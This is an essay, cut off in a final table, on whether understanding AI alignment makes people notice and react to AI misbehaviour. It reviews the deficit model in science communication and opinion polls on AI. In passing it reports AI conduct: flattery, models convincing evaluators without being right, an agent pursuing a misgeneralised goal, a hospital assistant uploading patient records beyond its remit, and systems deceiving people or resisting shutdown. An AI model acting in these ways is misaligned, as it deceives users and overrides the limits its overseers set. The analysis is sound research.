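# Does Understanding AI Alignment Change How People React When AI Systems Misbehave?

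## The claim that people are unworried because they do not understand

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers, its users or society intend. Researchers also use the term for the work of achieving that match. Many of them assume that people are unconcerned about misaligned AI because they do not understand alignment, and that an explanation would make them notice AI misbehaviour and respond to it. The first part of this assumption is the deficit claim about AI. It resembles the deficit model, an older view in science communication that the public holds attitudes experts think mistaken because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge corrects those attitudes.

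Whether the claim is true matters to anyone who funds explanatory articles, warning labels or school lessons about AI. It is hard to test as worded because "understand", "unconcerned" and "misaligned" can each mean several things.

### Alignment and value failure

Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data, reward the outputs that score well, and adjust the numbers inside the model until the scores improve, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The resulting behaviour can differ from what anyone wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. First, the goal developers set may not fully match the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them right more often. Second, a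 model may learn the wrong general rule from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot.

The definition does not specify whose intentions count, and developers and users can intend different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that refuses a user's instruction because it contradicts the system's alignment training. Here, the developer's greater control over the system reduces the user's. A user's annoyance with a system therefore does not necessarily mean that the system is misaligned.

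A value failure occurs when an AI system works technically but pursues or expresses the wrong ends, for example by flattering, deceiving, discriminating or exceeding its authority. It differs from a malfunction, in which the system breaks, and from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm. Misuse is easier to distinguish from a value failure than malfunction is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even a future system well aligned with human goals would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

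The line between value failure and malfunction is less settled. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and they file misalignment under that heading. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, complain that researchers use the term "value misalignment" inconsistently, and offer a formal scheme. An AI agent, meaning a system that can act through software tools, receives a scenario made up of a context, a request and a set of tools, and produces an action. Something has gone wrong whenever the action falls outside the set that fits human ethical norms. The name for the failure then depends on the scenario and on the state of the agent:

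| Scenario | Agent | A harmful action counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Any | Misuse |
| Any | Deliberately compromised | Misuse |
| Benign | Normal but unreliable | Malfunction |
| Benign | Normal and reliable | Misalignment |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by the cause of the harmful output. An output is misaligned if it arises from "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse, meaning factors in the system or its training, such as a badly chosen reward. If the cause is external, the output is a mistake. For example, an AI system makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral. This suggests a rough test, which is whether more information or skill would fix the problem or whether what the system has learned to aim at would have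 to change.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and receives a court case that does not exist. Chen and colleagues class such fabrications, or hallucinations, as malfunctions that come from limited capability. That classification may be incomplete. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound as confident as possible. A bad reward is an intrinsic reason in DeepMind's sense. It seems best to treat the chatbot's confident tone as a value failure, even though the invented case itself may be a plain error.

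Even a biased hiring tool, which looks more clear-cut, is hard to classify without knowing why it rejects people. Software that ranks applicants by their similarity to past recruits might mark women down without being broken. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats a similar case, loan software that disproportionately rejects minority applicants, as misalignment. But the same pattern of rejections could come from a malfunction, if the software garbled accented names and lost those applications, or from misuse, if an employer had asked for the exclusion. And if an employer likes the biased ranking, the tool is aligned with its user but misaligned with society.

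Chen and colleagues give an example of an agent that exceeds its instructions. An AI assistant called Lyra summarises patient records at a hospital overwhelmed with patients, and a doctor is pressing for the next summary. Nobody suggests a short cut, but Lyra uploads the records to an outside service to speed things up. Under their scheme this is misalignment, because the scenario is benign and the agent works. One can object that this verdict depends on a confidentiality rule the reader supplies, since somebody gave Lyra the upload tool and no message in the example forbids its use. Still, most people would expect a hospital assistant to follow that rule without being told.

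Their example of a malfunction is useful to compare with Lyra. A software update mixes up two functions, so an ordinary request for a patient's record releases private details. In both cases, the patient learns only that the data leaked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who is mainly responsible for them, acknowledges that many real cases have several causes or can't be sorted at all. Ordinary users can hardly sort them better from the outside, and evidence about how they react to wrong answers may not apply to flattery or deceit.

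### Four things called understanding

At a minimum, "understanding AI" means having heard of it. A person with factual knowledge knows more, for instance that a chatbot's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Conceptual knowledge of alignment means knowing why a trained system can come to pursue goals nobody intended, as in the story of the coin. Practical skill is the ability to get good work out of a system and to check it. Researchers often combine knowledge and skill under the name AI literacy, which they measure by testing people or asking them to rate themselves. Self-ratings are easier to collect, but they reflect confidence as well as competence.

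Someone can know a lot about machine learning and little about AI alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who were on average considerably more familiar with machine-learning ideas than with AI safety ideas. Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar than others with machine-learning and engineering concepts. The sample is small and respondents rated their own familiarity, but if a professor of machine learning can lack conceptual knowledge of alignment, a quiz on how chatbots work is a poor measure of that knowledge in the public.

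Advocates disagree about which kind of understanding people need. *KISS AI Safety* calls jargon unnecessary in public and offers a short pitch that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people, that nobody understands how these machines work, and that the evidence so far is that they lie and cheat. A listener who accepts this has learned that there is something to fear, but probably could not explain why training produces the lying and cheating. The pitch may not require that explanation.

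### From noticing to acting

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. Salience is how readily the risk comes to mind unprompted and how it ranks against other worries. A person can score high on concern and close to zero on salience, and neither directly measures how that person reacts when an AI system misbehaves in front of them. Reacting has four stages: noticing that something is wrong, attributing it to a cause, judging how bad it is and who is to blame, and acting.

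*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, makes a similar point about attitudes in general. What people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. The review analyses a database of about 1,800 survey questions, the vast majority of which measure what people think.

An invented case shows how one stage can occur without another. Ruth and Daniel each show a chatbot the same business plan, which is to deliver soup by bicycle for £8 a bowl. Ingredients, packaging and the rider cost £9 a bowl. The chatbot calls the plan strong and well judged. Ruth knows about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Daniel has never heard of it, but he once ran a café.

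Knowing about sycophancy may make Ruth distrust the praise at once, but she still has to do the arithmetic, and Daniel is more likely to spot the missing pound. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty AI output from sound output, and the response threshold is how much suspicion a person needs before calling an output faulty. If learning the word "sycophancy" has only lowered Ruth's threshold, she will also dismiss deserved praise for a good plan.

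Ruth is better placed to explain the cause. She can guess that raters gave higher marks to agreeable answers during training, which is one of the explanations for sycophancy in the DeepMind paper. After finding the error, Daniel may decide that the chatbot is bad at sums. He would be mistaking a value failure for a malfunction, and next week he may trust its favourable opinion of his job application because no sums are involved.

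Either of them could judge the chatbot more harshly. Ruth may shrug because she expected flattery, while Daniel may feel cheated if a friend later explains it to him. Ruth could ask the chatbot for the strongest objections to her plan, complain to the company, or carry on as before because she enjoys the praise. Daniel could drop the plan and never learn that there was anything to report. A study that recorded only who opened a soup business would miss nearly all of these reactions.

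### How to read the studies

A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). It does not show why they do. Knowledge of AI and worry about it could rise together because either one causes the other, or because a third thing, such as an interest in technology news, causes both.

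In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives something, such as a lesson on alignment. Those who don't receive it are the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the lesson caused the difference.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience's views changed after a talk and discussion at Harvard about existential risk from AI, broadly the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The correlation between people's prior familiarity with the subject and the size of their shift was −0.38, so those who had known least tended to shift most. We would expect this if the deficit claim were true, but also if newcomers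 had started lower and had more room to rise, or if they were readier to go along with a speaker. People who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be representative of the public. A control group that heard a talk on another subject would have helped to separate these explanations.

Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average, and the effect is:

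effect = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a leaflet raises the average from 50 to 54. The effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists usually call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of the leaflet is more worried than about 58% of people who did not read it, compared with 50% if the leaflet had no effect.

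### The five premises

The essay *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* makes this claim directly. It says most people lack the basics and imagine that AI is hand-written code its makers can read and control. It argues that people "tend to have appropriate reactions" when someone explains otherwise, and that enough awareness would put political pressure on the US government. The essay gives no data to show that explanations produce these reactions. *Effective AI Outreach* offers some evidence from a pilot study, in which 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Without a matching figure for a control group, it is hard to know how much of that change the article caused.

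Other versions of the claim concern a different audience or predict a different result. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, from July 2026, applies it to policymakers and holds that good safety practices go unused "because awareness is low". *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* contains a gloomier forecast that a public that understood the arguments would crash the stock market and break laws. Whether hopeful or gloomy, these writers assume that knowledge drives the reaction.

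Taken apart, the claim and the hopes that rest on it come to five premises, each of which could fail separately.

1. The public knows little about alignment. Surveys of representative samples would refute this if they tested conceptual knowledge, instead of asking people to rate themselves, and found that most people had it.

2. Public concern is low. Polls in which majorities say that they are worried would refute this. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* itself reports wide bipartisan agreement that AI threatens human existence, provided that someone directs people's attention to the question. That sounds more like low salience than low concern, and the remedies may differ.

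3. Lack of knowledge explains the lack of concern. Evidence against this would be a finding that better-informed people worry no more than others, or experiments in which an explanation raised knowledge and left concern where it was. The picture is already untidy: Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks. There are rival explanations too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributes the public's failure to mobilise partly to psychological barriers, among them the universal tendency to avoid reminders of death. If that is right, a clearer account of the danger could leave people as passive as before.

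4. People who understand or worry more are better at noticing failures. Experiments would refute this if informed or worried participants told faulty output from sound output no better than anyone else. A general rise in suspicion, like Ruth's, would not rescue it.

5. People who notice a failure respond in ways that matter. The premise fails if users see that a system has flattered or misled them and rely on it as much as before, or if their complaints change nothing. Action can also begin without any lesson in alignment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people who are already taking action over AI, "however imprecisely", out of deep feelings of unfairness and demoralisation. If so, understanding alignment is not necessary for action, though it might still change what people ask for.

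## The deficit model in science communication and its critics

The third premise, that a lack of knowledge explains the lack of concern, is a version of an idea that researchers have debated for about forty years. In the 1980s, scientists and governments in North America and Europe feared that a more sceptical public would lead to cuts in research funding. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, describe how this fear prompted a programme of research on the public understanding of science. Early surveys found that most people knew little textbook science. From 1988, many of these surveys used a true-or-false quiz with statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made".

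Proponents of the deficit model used this finding to explain why people resisted nuclear power, microwave cooking or genetic science. They held that the resistance came from ignorance and fear, and would weaken if people understood the science. They expected informed people both to view the technology more favourably and to agree more with experts. These go together when experts favour the technology, but not when experts are alarmed by it.

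### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

The best-known case against the model comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne drew on long interviews with hill farmers there who had received official advice about fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. Officials at first called the effects negligible. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against an official limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. That looked long enough because a lamb loses half its caesium about every 12 days, so one at 1,500 becquerels per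 kilogram would fall below the limit in about a week if it ate no more.

The lambs did take in more caesium. The official forecast rested on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up, but the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. It passed through the roots into the grass and back into the sheep. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area.

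From August, farmers could sell lambs that failed a radiation test if they were marked with paint, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Scientists still expected the contamination to fall soon and advised farmers to wait. Farmers who waited found that it had not fallen, and they lost their compensation because they had missed the selling period.

The farmers knew things that would have improved the advice. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms are always short of valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists fenced sheep into plots on the fellside to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later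 quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

Many farmers also doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The most persistent contamination lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. Scientists said that the ratio of caesium isotopes in the samples matched Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains relatively little of it. Caesium from Sellafield should contain about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, and fresh fallout from Chernobyl about two to one.

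When Wynne's team asked farmers why they did not believe this, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 Windscale fire. The interviewers did not recognise this as an answer at first. The farmers meant that the authorities had misled them before, and experts had just been wrong twice, with equal confidence and without admitting it. Scientists later conceded that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the Windscale fire.

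Wynne blames the institutions because a clearer lesson in radiochemistry would have fixed none of this. The officials lacked the relevant knowledge, which was about peat and hill farming, and they presented a guess as a certainty. The farmers were used to uncertainty and saw plenty of it when inspectors measured their sheep. One watched an inspector retest 13 or 14 animals that had failed and reduce the number of failures to three. Wynne also warns against treating trust as something communicators can simply add. People decide whom to trust from their past dealings with an institution and from whether its advice respects what they know and who they are.

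Interviews in one district can't show how often experts fail in this way. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of the book that reprinted the study, called its results "hardly surprising" but accepted that the official advice rested on a false model of caesium. The farmers were not always right either. They accused the scientists both of hiding what they knew and of not knowing, and Wynne acknowledges that these charges contradict each other if taken literally. The farmers' distrust made them alert, but they couldn't tell from it exactly what had gone wrong.

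The last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years. Nisbet, a radiation-protection scientist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions, reports that farmers' relations with local officials and scientists improved once the farmers helped to measure their own sheep and discussed the results, though they never stopped mistrusting central government.

### Small correlations in many countries

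In the dispute over the deficit model, survey researchers tended to emphasize knowledge, while interviewers tended to emphasize trust and context. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in Society*, used quantitative methods to test ideas from both camps together. They found that knowledge was clearly important for people's attitudes to science, but that it interacted with other factors in ways the simple deficit model omits.

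Allum and colleagues then pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. For each survey, they estimated how well scores on a knowledge quiz predicted attitudes to science, after adjusting for age, sex and education. On average, a score one standard deviation higher predicted an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. A simple correlation of 0.08 would account for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes (0.08² = 0.0064).

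The average conceals large differences between fields, which appear when one adds up the coefficients in their statistical model:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03, effectively zero |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
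| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

Country mattered much less than field. Differences between countries made up only about 10% of the variation in the effects.

The negative figure for environmental science is tiny. One of the questions behind it asked whether science can fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. A knowledgeable person might disagree because she takes those problems seriously, and the analysis would count her as less favourable to science. The surveys cannot show how many people reasoned this way.

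Nearly all of these countries were rich or middle-income democracies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 149,014 people in 144 countries, using a 2018 survey. People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco. Adjusted for personal and national characteristics, the effect was 0.16, close to the earlier 0.14.

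Such consistency is unusual in international surveys, but the measure of knowledge was poor. It combined three questions, which asked respondents whether studying diseases is part of science, how well they had understood a definition of science just read aloud, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. Sturgis and colleagues admit the weakness and argue that a better test would probably have shown a stronger relationship. That is plausible, since random measurement error usually weakens a correlation. However, the only question about vaccines tested whether respondents had heard of them, not whether they understood how vaccines work.

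### Better informed and further apart

Climate change is a different case for the deficit model, because experts are worried and the public is supposedly too calm. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the view that people underrate the danger because they know too little science and reason poorly with numbers. If that view were right, people who score higher on science literacy and numeracy should worry more.

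A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered a science quiz and solved 14 mathematical word problems. Those with higher scores worried very slightly less about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a plain account of the same research, reports that the less concerned respondents got an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions right, compared with 12.3 for the more concerned.

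Values predicted concern far better than knowledge did. In Kahan and colleagues' study, "hierarchical individualists", who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference, gave an average rating of 3.15, while "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective provision, gave 7.4. Higher scores were associated with slightly more concern among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers, who were best equipped to follow the science.

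Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can lose him his friends. Someone who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City has good reason to share his colleagues' doubts, and a better education helps him find arguments for them. Kahan and colleagues present this explanation as provisional and in need of experimental testing. The correlations within each group are also about as weak as those that critics of the deficit model call trivial, so it would be inconsistent to emphasize one set and dismiss the other. The gap of more than four points between the groups is the more impressive result.

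Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested how general the pattern is across six issues, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, political or religious divisions were wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge. Education made no such difference on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which were also controversial but on which political and religious groups had not taken clear public positions. The climate analysis included only 141 people, so it adds little to Kahan and colleagues' findings.

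Neither study followed anyone as they learned something new. In *Contested science*, researchers showed people evidence and recorded how their beliefs changed. Only about 12% became more extreme in the direction they already leaned on climate change, and about 9% did on nanotechnology. So wide gaps among educated people do not imply that an explanation will usually push its readers further apart.

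### The argument about causation

Defenders of the deficit model can fairly say that critics rejected it too soon. A positive relationship between knowledge of science and attitudes toward it that appears in 143 of 144 countries needs some explanation, and Allum and colleagues conclude that there is at least a grain of truth in the saying "to know science is to love it".

Critics answer that none of these surveys shows that knowledge causes support. People who already like science may read more about it, or good schooling may increase both knowledge of science and liking for it. Sturgis and colleagues accept that knowledge and attitudes could influence each other, and that experiments in giving people information have had mixed results at best. Even a fully causal effect would be modest. If a programme raised average knowledge by a whole standard deviation, which would be extraordinary, an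 effect of 0.14 would make attitudes 0.14 standard deviations more favourable, which is below the usual threshold for even a small effect.

In a more recent defence, *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (July 2026), Besley and Yeo argue that the well-known weak correlation concerns only a narrow kind of knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. They look at communication more broadly and point to substantial evidence that messages can change beliefs and feelings when they cover risks and benefits, what other people do, what the audience can do, and whether the people involved deserve trust. One-way messages can also work if they are well designed. This seems right, but it supports communication more than it supports the deficit model, because telling someone what her neighbours do may change how she acts without filling a gap in her scientific knowledge.

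### Why experts keep the model

Yeo had earlier co-written *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016), a critique of the deficit model that examines why scientists hold on to it. Part of the reason is their training. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes and may expect the same of everyone else. Few study communication or the research on how people form opinions.

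Simis and colleagues also surveyed scientists at one American university. Those with a higher opinion of the social sciences were less likely to hold the deficit model about nanotechnology, but the relationship was weak and only marginally significant. About 75% of the scientists' coded comments about "the public" treated it as a group that did not include the scientist, and 18% were openly negative; one respondent wrote that "most people are idiots".

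The deficit model also suits policymakers. Ignorance is a single problem with an obvious remedy, education, which schools already provide and which politicians can support even when they disagree about values. Changing how an institution behaves is harder. Simis and colleagues admit that their own proposal to teach scientists more social science also relies on deficit thinking.

### What changes when knowledge is supposed to bring worry

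The deficit claim about AI keeps the diagnosis and reverses the classic prediction:

| Version | What the public supposedly lacks | What knowledge should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Textbook science | Support for science and technology |
| Climate change | Science and skill with numbers | Concern about climate change |
| AI | An understanding of alignment | Concern about misaligned AI |

Climate change is therefore a closer precedent than nuclear power or genetically modified food. Kahan and colleagues tested a claim of the same form, that ignorance explains apathy about climate change, and their results did not support it. But they measured general science knowledge and numeracy, and a person can do well on both without any conceptual knowledge of alignment.

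All three versions assume that an informed person will end up agreeing with the explainer. This is harder to justify for AI than for climate change, because AI experts disagree about how dangerous misalignment is. Suppose a woman reads a good article on alignment, understands it, and decides that engineers will probably solve the problem. It would be odd to say that she still has a knowledge deficit because she is no more concerned than before.

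The criticism of top-down communication applies whichever way the message is meant to influence people. In the newsletter article *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed*, Illingworth (2026) compares AI literacy courses with the official advice given to sheep farmers in Cumbria. He describes committees of senior academics that decide what staff need to know, package it into workshops and judge success by attendance, without asking what staff already understand or fear. His main target is training in how to use AI, and the analogy can't establish whether lessons on alignment work. Yet an article on alignment can make the same mistake if its writer never finds out what readers already think.

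The criticism that the deficit model neglects trust also applies to AI, where the choice of messenger may be more complicated. In Cumbria, the government imposed the restrictions and its scientists explained them. With AI, the explanation may come from a company that sells the system, a researcher it employs or a campaigner who wants to stop the system, and listeners have reason to ask which. Overconfidence can hurt an alarming message as much as a reassuring one. Officials who promised that the ban would last three weeks lost credibility when it did not end, and a campaigner who predicts a catastrophe in a particular year runs a similar risk.

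The Cumbrian case also weakens the deficit claim more directly. The farmers did not need to learn radiochemistry to become suspicious, because they could judge the authorities by their record and compare the forecasts with what happened to their own sheep. If people can come to distrust AI companies in the same way, they do not need to understand alignment to be concerned, and a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for why people stay calm.

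Lay knowledge is only partly useful for judging AI systems. A nurse may see that an AI-written summary leaves out something important about a patient, much as a hill farmer could see how a fence would affect a flock. But hill farmers drew on generations of experience with sheep, and nobody has that much experience with chatbots. Knowing a job well helps people spot a bad answer, but it helps much less in working out why the system gave it, or whether the system behaves differently when its developers are testing it.

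One political objection to the deficit model is that blaming ignorance lets officials dismiss justified criticism of a technology. This objection applies much less to explaining alignment, because people who do so generally want the public to be more critical of AI. They can still be condescending, for example if they tell someone who fears for her job that she is worried about the wrong thing.

The positive correlations between knowledge of science and support for it do not carry over to AI, because a person can approve of science while fearing misaligned AI. People who know more science tend to like technology slightly more, which a careless reader could take as evidence against the AI claim. The differences between fields also mean that no field's figure can safely be applied to AI. The result for genetically modified food is more useful, because knowledge of biology predicted attitudes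 there better than general science knowledge did. A fair test of the AI claim would likewise have to measure conceptual knowledge of alignment.

An explanation of alignment also describes a risk, which makes it closer than a textbook fact to the kind of message Besley and Yeo defend. But their list of useful ingredients includes what the audience can do, and a lesson on how training goes wrong may leave that out.

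Polarisation is the hardest finding to apply to AI. Drummond and Fischhoff found it only on issues where political or religious groups had taken sides. If Americans of both parties agree about the danger of AI, as one of the advocacy essays holds, AI is closer to genetically modified food than to climate change for now. If the parties took opposite sides, teaching people about alignment might mainly give each side better arguments.

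## What the public knows about AI and how worried it is

Pollsters have often asked how people feel about AI but seldom what they know about it. There is therefore much better evidence about the second premise (that concern is low) than about the first (that people know little about alignment).

### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research quizzed 2,301 US adults on how chatbots work. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of their data, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew how:

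| Question | Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it answers? | It guesses which words come next (correct) | 28% |
| | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
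| | A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Guessing at random among the four answers to the second question would give an average score of 25%, so 28% is poor. Regular chatbot users did no better, at 27%.

The quiz is slightly unfair because many chatbots now search the web before answering, and a user who has seen this has some reason to choose the database option. Developers also pay people to write example answers for training, though these are only part of the training process.

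The most important mistake for alignment is the belief that programmers wrote the rules. Someone who believes this will probably see bad behaviour as either a bug or something the company wanted, because they don't expect a model to have a goal that nobody chose. Anyone with conceptual knowledge of alignment knows that a model learns from its training, and should get the first question right, so at most about 39% of American adults had such knowledge at the time. The real share was probably much lower, since many people know that chatbots learn from text but not how the learning can go wrong.

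People know more about what chatbots get wrong than about how they work. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 74% agreed that an AI system can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% rejected the idea that internet access stops it from making things up. Just over half said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 40% said they knew what it means to say that AI is "hallucinating", so a quiz that used the word would have underestimated how many people know about the problem.

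Two other statements in the survey relate more closely to alignment. Just 15% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone misuses it, while 49% disagreed and 36% took no position. But about 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Taken literally, that statement means misalignment can't happen, but some who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt.

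### Awareness and self-ratings

Almost everyone has heard of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for its report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and only 3% had heard nothing. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

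People rate their own knowledge more modestly. In March 2026, 14% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal about AI and 31% that they knew a good amount. The total was 45%, compared with 47% a year earlier.

These ratings may reveal little about what people know. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. It also tested them on whether AI can already do each of 16 things. Of those who got at least 12 right, 35% said they had a "working knowledge" of AI, compared with 24% of those who got seven or fewer right. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small for groups so far apart on the test.

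The same test comes closest to measuring knowledge of alignment. Most people knew that AI can recommend films and cannot feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that AI systems can already deceive humans, and fewer knew that these systems can act to prevent their own shutdown. However, someone could learn from a headline that misaligned systems may do these things without knowing why they would.

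No published survey of a representative sample appears to test that. Pollsters could easily write one that describes the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin, and asks whether the cause was a programming error, sabotage, or the agent learning something that fit its training but wasn't what its developers intended. Until someone does this, we can only infer from questions about other things that the first premise is probably true.

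### How worried people are

The longest regular series on concern in the United States comes from Pew, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the results in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, with the "more concerned" figure also given for two age groups:

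| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. Overall concern has been flat since then because adults under 30 became more concerned while those aged 50 to 64 became less so.

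The Pew question covers any worry about AI, and many people are probably worried about jobs. In the June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the total of 73%. But in December 2025 YouGov found that almost the same share of people in Britain, 75%, were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though fewer were very concerned (29%) than in the US.

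In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 American adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

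Concern has grown in Britain too. In June 2026, the national statistics office, the ONS, found that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% saw more benefits than risks. When asked how AI could harm their own lives, 81% chose difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% chose the use of their data without consent, and 7% expected no harm.

Neither country is necessarily typical. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an older and broader international survey from October 2022, in which 71% disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". This figure measures support for regulation, which people can want even for a technology that doesn't frighten them.

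On this evidence, the second premise is wrong about concern in the United States and Britain. Most people in both countries say they are worried when asked about the most serious dangers, and only a small minority see mainly benefits.

### How the question changes the answer

It is harder to say exactly how many people are worried, because the figure depends heavily on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults, found in June and July that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years. That is well below Pew's 52% from the same summer. Several of the figures look like this side by side:

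| Source | Question | Worried answer | Hopeful answer | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
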